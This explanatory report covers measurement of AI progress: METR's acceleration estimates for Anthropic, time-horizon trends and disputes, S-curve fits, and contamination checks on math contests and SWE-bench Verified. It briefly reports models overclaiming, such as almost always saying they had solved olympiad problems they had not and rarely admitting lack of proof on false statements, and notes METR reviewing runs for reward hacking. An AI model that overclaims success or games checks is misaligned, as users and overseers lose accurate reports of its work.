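On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range for this estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison period begins at about the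 time of Epoch AI's bend, so this would be a second speed-up.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer models that the public cannot use. The blog thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is real, but concedes that the data from released models alone would also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace.

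Mythos also shows how much the choice of tests matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's index it appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and that mathematics accounts for more of the change at the top of Epoch AI's. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks they cannot inspect.

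Epoch AI's public scores don't settle whether progress sped up after October 2025. The record rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by 18.2 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. But no model had beaten that record when Epoch AI downloaded the data on 1 September. Extending the later period by two months, to mid-August, lowers its rate to 14.4 points a year, or 1.1 times the earlier one.

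METR lists reasons why its figure could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old rate, then by this estimate about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 comes from AI assistance, and without it the company would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate.

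In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed is different from a company's. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

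Tadepalli (2026) bases an objection on that waiting in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. He models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, the rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If research compute doubles as well, the rate doubles. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

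His claim is compatible with METR's finding on compute, which covered compute for training models, not for trying out ideas. But his argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and the exponents are assumptions. If the company bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, one could also fairly credit AI with some of the computers' contribution. The same difficulty arises in dividing the gains of reasoning models between training and longer answers.

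Outsiders cannot settle this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the question either.

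There are some reasons to trust the overall finding. METR does not accept payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates provide access and free use of their models. It also criticised its host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The 80% figure deserves much less confidence than the doubling, because most of the reasoning behind it is not public.

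### Other laboratories and the role of algorithms

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited more compute and organisational investment. The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different private indices, so their reports do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have sped up when Google DeepMind had not, or its index may give more weight to the skills that improved fastest.

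Faster progress without faster growth in training compute most likely comes from better algorithms and data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and he says that public estimates have typically been too high.

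Ho and colleagues had tried to measure algorithmic progress from outside the laboratories. They assumed that a model's ability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, assuming that models in the same generation share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 units a year among the leading models, more than half of the total rise in ability of 0.55 units a year. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9, a laboratory needed only about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same ability.

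The estimate is very uncertain, with a full range from 1 to 50 times a year. The first two Llama generations imply a fourfold or fivefold annual gain, and the third implies a twentyfold gain. The formula also counts only training compute, so it attributes any improvement from longer reasoning to better algorithms. This probably inflates the estimate for the period since reasoning models arrived. Kaplan's remark about public estimates raises the possibility of an error in the other direction. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, algorithms account for more of the rise than the formula indicates.

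## Time horizons: measuring progress without a fixed top score

Benchmark percentages stop at 100, and a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon avoids both problems by measuring models in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best models' time horizon rose from about half a minute in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, and growth sped up from 2024. The latest figures are very uncertain because the models now fail few of METR's tasks.

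### From human time to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
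2. METR gives the model a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
3. METR fits an S-curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's two horizons.

The curve is the one from item response theory, with the logarithm of the 50% horizon *h* as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length *t* as the difficulty. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

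P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here the difficulty comes from human times instead of the models' own results, which gives the scale a unit that people can understand.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks, so success falls rather slowly as tasks get longer.

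The horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the model works. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a horizon of about two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes work that anyone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

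The scale has no top score because a task can take a person a week or a year. But METR can only find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50% if the model fails some of the tasks. If the model solves most of the longest tasks in the suite, the 50% point lies beyond them and the horizon has to be extrapolated.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

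The table uses version 1.1 for the models that version covers. The figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's chart, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | About 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
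| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Time horizons, like the ECI, show a slow year after GPT-4. The horizon grew by less than half in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then eightfold in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. Reasoning training does not explain all of that rise. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that METR treats as state of the art. One of them, a chat model, came out in October 2024, a month after o1-preview.

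METR's trend lines depend on the period and the task suite:

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The yearly growth is 2^(365 / doubling time in days). METR rounds 196 days to seven months, so the first row shows slightly more than 3.3-fold growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about version 1.1, gives the new pace as tenfold a year, which is reasonable as a round number because METR's figures for recent models range from under fivefold to 17-fold a year.

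Growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run trend on both task suites, but how much faster depends on the suite. When METR moved from the original suite to version 1.1, its estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap considerably, at 129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 days on version 1.1. Epoch AI's curve fits on the time horizon also favoured an acceleration.

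METR also switched evaluation software for version 1.1. When it ran five models on the original tasks with both systems, the time-horizon estimates differed by up to about a third. Some rose and others fell, partly by chance. Differences of this size matter when comparing two models with similar estimates, but they are small compared with the ninetyfold growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

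The additional long tasks in version 1.1 helped for about a month, until Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Version 1.1 had cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 66 hours, or 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours. METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14½ hours, before it corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March.

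Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the suite nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that it had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

An example shows why the interval becomes so wide. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and β is 0.6. A model that succeeds on 60% of them gets a horizon of about 31 hours, and one that succeeds on 70% gets about 66 hours. With 31 long tasks, the gap between those success rates is about three tasks. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

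David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 result that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. That is right about those few months, but the large rise since 2024 is not in doubt, because even at 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 60 times GPT-4o's.

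METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR needed much longer tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above that.

Marcus has a point when he objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the suite has run out of hard enough tasks only at the 50% level. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, well inside the range the tasks cover. The 80% horizon is therefore the better guide to the newest models on this suite, and also closer to what most users need. The two horizons do not always move together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

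Marcus would also like figures for 95% or 99% success. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other, but it has not measured this.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. This shows that fast growth continued on longer tasks. It doesn't suggest that growth changed speed again, because the pace lies between version 1.1's figures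 for models since 2023 and since 2024.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR chose judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

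Models made some progress on these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless the bar is lower than real usefulness or the two findings cover different models.

Nobody can calculate a doubling time from such ratings, because a rating like "borderline" doesn't correspond to a number of hours. An expert also has to read every answer, and experts disagree. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

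The weakness in judgment is consistent with how reasoning models are trained, which relies on checkable answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the results and welcomed the more creative tests. METR's earlier tasks all have checkable answers, so the tenfold growth is evidence about work with clear success criteria. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Naam report much lower success on companies' internal tasks at a given task length.

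### Disputes over the tasks and the testers

Several criticisms of METR's graph predate the update. The Decoder writes that the test "only covers 14 samples" and refers readers to a critique by Shashwat Goel. That figure is wrong for the whole suite, which had 170 tasks at the time. But few of those tasks were in the range of lengths that the best models reached in 2025, and those few had a large influence on the estimates. Hundreds of one-minute tasks would be little help in determining whether a model's horizon is two hours or four. METR responded by adding long tasks, first in version 1.1 and again in November.

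In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed too few people and that they were a biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It accepts that the times are probably too long in one respect, because the testers come to each task without context. A "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less.

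These errors affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR's average also leaves out people who failed a task and might have needed much longer. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out makes the horizons too short, whereas the testers' lack of context makes them too long.

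ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might alter the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, its time estimates for the long tasks are too low, and the horizon has grown faster than METR reports. Checking this would require data on individual testers, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own paper provides evidence for this. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR agrees that real work is messier, and it found that models did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it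 expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and it is a poor basis for that prediction. However, the growth on self-contained software tasks is real, and none of his objections explains why models got so much better at them in three years.

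### An S-curve in the same data

METR fits an exponential trend, which has no upper limit. Ge and colleagues of the Wharton School argued in February 2026 that the data support a plateau equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of METR's 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer hours each month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had considered an S-curve in its 2025 paper but put the inflection far in the future.

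Placing the inflection in the past is a strong claim, because an S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. The horizon could then double only once more. On the original suite, METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which fall on either side of the inflection date, so the curve would have to level off at about three and a half hours.

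The early inflection depends largely on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised the squared error in raw time, whereas METR works with logarithms. If a curve is 20% too low for every model, it misses GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by about 1 minute and GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by about 35. After squaring, the newer model's error counts roughly 1,000 times as much. The last few models therefore largely determine the fit, and those before 2024 barely affect it. During 2025 the horizon, measured in minutes, happened to rise in a fairly straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does.

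When a trend is fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, a 20% error counts the same for every model. That seems better for a quantity that grows by multiples, particularly because the uncertainty grows with it. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so fitting raw time gives the most weight to the least certain measurements.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR did not try to minimise this error and both curves were fitted to the data used to test them.

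They also propose a model that explains why progress might look exponential for a while:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve over time. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for chat models. If base ability levels off at a horizon of 10 minutes and reasoning eventually multiplies it by 20, the total horizon levels off at 200 minutes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, reasoning became the main source of growth as progress in base models slowed, and only another breakthrough of similar size can keep the horizon growing exponentially.

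This is a plausible account of the change in 2024, and it resembles Ord's argument that the gains from reinforcement learning will be hard to repeat, but the evidence for it is thin. The model has many parameters for 15 data points, and Ge and colleagues say the assumption that the two abilities multiply still needs substantial testing. When they tried a version in which both abilities grow exponentially, its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simpler exponential. This suggests that the fitting method affects these comparisons at least as much as the shape of the curve does.

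Results from 2026 count heavily against the simple S-curve. The paper's data end with the record-setter before Opus 4.5, although METR had published its Opus 4.5 estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes seven weeks before the paper appeared. That estimate was already above the curve's plateau, though its confidence interval included the plateau. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview followed at about 12 and 16 hours. Part of the difference comes from the new suite, which gives 2025 models longer horizons. Repeating the calculation with version 1.1 figures gives a plateau of about five and a half hours, which is close to the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval but only a third of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

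The model with separate base and reasoning abilities is harder to refute, because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and levels off only afterwards. Both the model and the exponential gave forecasts that were too low. If GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours had doubled every seven months, it would have reached just under nine hours by May 2026, about half of METR's estimate for Mythos Preview. METR's November update also shows no plateau, but it came less than six months after the predicted inflection. As METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted plateau. The 2026 results make a limit of a few hours very unlikely but give little evidence of whether growth will level off at several weeks or several years.

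## Fresh, altered and hidden questions: how much of the gain carries over

A model can score highly on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Contamination, targeting and faults in the test can all cause this. In a multiple-choice exam, for instance, poorly written wrong options can let a model pick the right answer without the question.

The table lists which checks can detect each problem.

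| Check | Contamination | Targeting | Faults in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Yes | No | No |
| Altered versions of old questions | Partly | No | Sometimes |
| Questions kept off the internet | Mostly | No | No |
| A different task that needs the same ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert review of the questions and scoring | No | No | Yes |

The o3 preview probably had not memorised the answers to ARC Prize's test puzzles, because they were hidden. But OpenAI had trained the model on similar public puzzles, so its score may still partly reflect training aimed at the benchmark.

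### New mathematics contests

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, gives them to models within hours or days of each contest, before developers could realistically train on them. Each model answers every question four times, and its score is the average.

The jump of late 2024 also appears on these new questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the February 2025 HMMT, a hard high-school tournament. Models released before September 2024, including GPT-4o, scored under 10%. Scores rose sharply with o1 and kept rising with later reasoning models. o1 came out before the tournament, so leaked questions cannot explain its lead. However, a search found similar older problems online for one of the 30 HMMT questions and for eight of the 30 in that year's AIME, mostly among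 the easier ones.

The researchers also estimated how much leakage had raised scores on older contests. They compared each model's 2024 and 2025 scores and used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if a contestant needed 60% to beat nine-tenths of the field in 2024 but only 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% on the 2025 contest should get about 60% on the 2024 contest.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, and a preview of QwQ-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include it. The method assumes that models and people find the same exam papers hard, so part of the excess could come from something other than training on the questions.

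### From final answers to proofs

The AIME and HMMT require only final answers, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires full proofs. Researchers can therefore use the USAMO to test whether training on checkable answers carries over to the closely related task of writing proofs.

Very little of the gain carried over at first. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and had experienced olympiad mathematicians grade the proofs out of 42 points. The best models released before the contest, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, averaged 2 points, just under 5%. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks.

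Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, a few days after the problems came out, although Petrov and colleagues describe it as available beforehand. A later MathArena paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), correctly gives the best earlier score as just below 5%.

Some of the mistakes look like side effects of training on checkable answers. Models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked for a proof, because boxing helps a program find the answer during training. On one problem, QwQ worked out that the answer was all even numbers, then boxed only the number 2. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases held in general, which often works when only the final number counts. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

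Scores on new proof contests then rose from 5% to 100% in 16 months.

| Contest | Model | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 | 5% | Human experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | Human experts |
| Putnam (undergraduate contest), December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 86% | Official jury |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | AI jury with human review |
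| IMO, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | AI auditors, with review by past IMO medallists |

The first four results come from MathArena and are not strictly comparable. For the 2025 IMO, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best one itself. One judge estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. DeepSeek's model also used a scaffold designed for proofs. GPT-5.5 came out a month after the 2026 USAMO, so leakage is unlikely but possible. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the month before that contest and still scored 47%, about ten times the best score of a year earlier.

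*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes a scaffold for long tasks, provides cleaner evidence. Its IMO problems came out after the training cutoff of every model in the study, and a proof earned points only if it was complete. Fable 5 solved all six problems with both AutoFyn and Anthropic's own scaffold, so AutoFyn does not explain its score. AutoFyn helped weaker models more, raising GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32 points, but none of them solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

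Official IMO graders marked a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models at the same contest. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

It is less clear how much new ability the rise required. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed in March 2025, and that Google's Deep Think merely realised this potential a few months later. That is plausible, because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the share of complete proofs. But laboratories also had good reason to train on proofs after the poor results of 2025, and results from new contests cannot distinguish general improvement from such targeted training.

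MathArena also sets questions from current research, which are harder to prepare for. It turns results from the abstracts of papers posted between January and April 2026 into questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of these 103 questions correctly without tools. When it had to write formal proofs of new results in the proof-checking language Lean, it succeeded on only 17%, although some of those proofs could need thousands of lines of code.

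### A detective game

Reasoning models also did better on a task far from mathematics and programming. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a tabletop game in which players read about a crime, visit locations for clues and answer questions such as how the victim died. The publisher does not distribute the case texts online, so models have probably never seen them, and laboratories have little reason to train models for the game.

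The model answers in its own words after the introduction and again after each location. GPT-4.1 grades each answer from 0 to 3, and its grades matched those of human markers 87% of the time, about as often as the markers agreed with each other. Players score higher overall for solving a case early as well as correctly. Because many clues arrive late, nobody can reach an overall score of 3, and the practical maximum is at least 2.45.

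GPT-4o scored 1.10, and GPT-4.1, the best chat model, scored 1.45, about the same as the human average of 1.43. Among reasoning models, o1 scored 1.66, GPT-5 2.10 and o3-pro 2.14, compared with 1.80 for the best human player. Over nine months of 2025, model performance rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to roughly the top 5%. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of this rise to steady improvement between releases and half to a step up with reasoning models.

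The comparison with people is weak because it rests on five students and 37 questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1 runs from the bottom of the human range to the 91st percentile. The gap between the two types of model is better supported, since GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 0.65 points, nearly four times the standard error of a single model's score.

Reasoning training alone was not enough, though. o3-mini, which once led MathArena's leaderboard, scored only 0.62 on the detective cases, far below GPT-4o. Its strength in competition mathematics did not carry over, perhaps because a small model lacks the general knowledge the cases require or loses track of the evidence.

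### Altered questions

Altering an old question takes less work than writing a new one. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changed the names and numbers in grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and models' scores fell. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as one saying that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, cut accuracy by up to 65%. Critics cited this as evidence that models matched patterns instead of reasoning. But the newest models in the study were OpenAI's first reasoning models, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

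Newer models handle small changes much better. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ashury-Tahan and others, which found that models become far less sensitive to such changes as their scores approach the maximum on a test.

However, a good result on altered questions is only weak evidence against contamination. In WHODUNIT, a test that Leelawat and Griffin describe, GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of published detective stories, and changing the characters' names lowered its accuracy by only 1% to 3%. But a model can remember a plot without the names, and it can reuse a method it remembers when only the numbers in a mathematics problem change. Balunovic and colleagues prefer new contests for this reason.

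Some alterations test whether a model notices an error. For its BrokenArXiv benchmark, MathArena takes results from new papers, alters them to make them false, and asks models to prove them. A model passes if it spots the falsehood or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 passed 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed under 5%. The statements are new, so memory of the test cannot explain these failures. One possible cause is training that rewards correct answers but gives no credit for admitting failure. Most models have improved faster at proving true statements than at recognising false ones.

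### Hidden questions

If leaked answers were the main reason for high scores, tests with hidden questions should take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues checked this in a study of 60 text benchmarks, nearly half of which were saturated. They chose most of the 60 from a pool of 190 benchmarks that appear in developers' reports. A team of 23 researchers recorded each test's age, size, format, availability and top five scores.

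The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not delay saturation. Older and smaller tests tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. The study's examples included ARC-AGI, whose first version has since become saturated.

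This is evidence against simple leakage as the main cause, because a model cannot recall an answer that was never in its training data. It does not rule out targeting, since developers usually know a hidden test's subject and format and can train on similar tasks. Replacing the questions does not solve this problem. LiveBench, which updates its questions regularly, had a saturation index of 0.99 even though its best models scored only about 79%.

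However, only four of the 60 tests were private. Even if private tests were about half as likely to be saturated as public ones, with a chance of 25%, a sample of four would still include two or more saturated tests about a quarter of the time. The saturation index also detects leakage poorly. If leaked answers helped only some of the top five models, their scores would spread out and the test would look less saturated.

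Private benchmarks also vary in how private they are. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Balunovic and colleagues add that makers of private benchmarks have given access to some organisations but not others.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has leaked answers and faulty scoring. OpenAI helped create the test but stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each audited task.

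The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4% of those examined. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they tested features that were not part of the task. Another 5.1% had other faults.

Faults like these lower scores because they reject working code. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's leaderboard in July 2026, though no model could score above 83.6% if all 82 tasks were impossible. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either many of those tasks were difficult but possible, or the model had access to details that the descriptions left out.

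OpenAI found signs of such knowledge in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software library Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1.

The company then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from a prompt that identified the task only by its ID.

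These examples show that contamination exists but not how many points it adds. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but gives no figure. Its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work is therefore stronger than the evidence it published. Even if all 82 faulty tasks were removed, Opus 5 would have solved at least 96% of the rest. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to abandon the test, since Anthropic held the record at the time, but the examples OpenAI published are specific enough for others to check.

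OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found some contamination there, but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### The size of the real gain

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points. If leakage added 10 to 20 points to o1's score and nothing to GPT-4o's, o1's lead without leakage would be 45 to 55 points, or about 70% to 85% of the original. This estimate is rough because it applies a typical excess from the checks to one model, but the similar jump on HMMT makes it very unlikely that leakage explains most of the gain.

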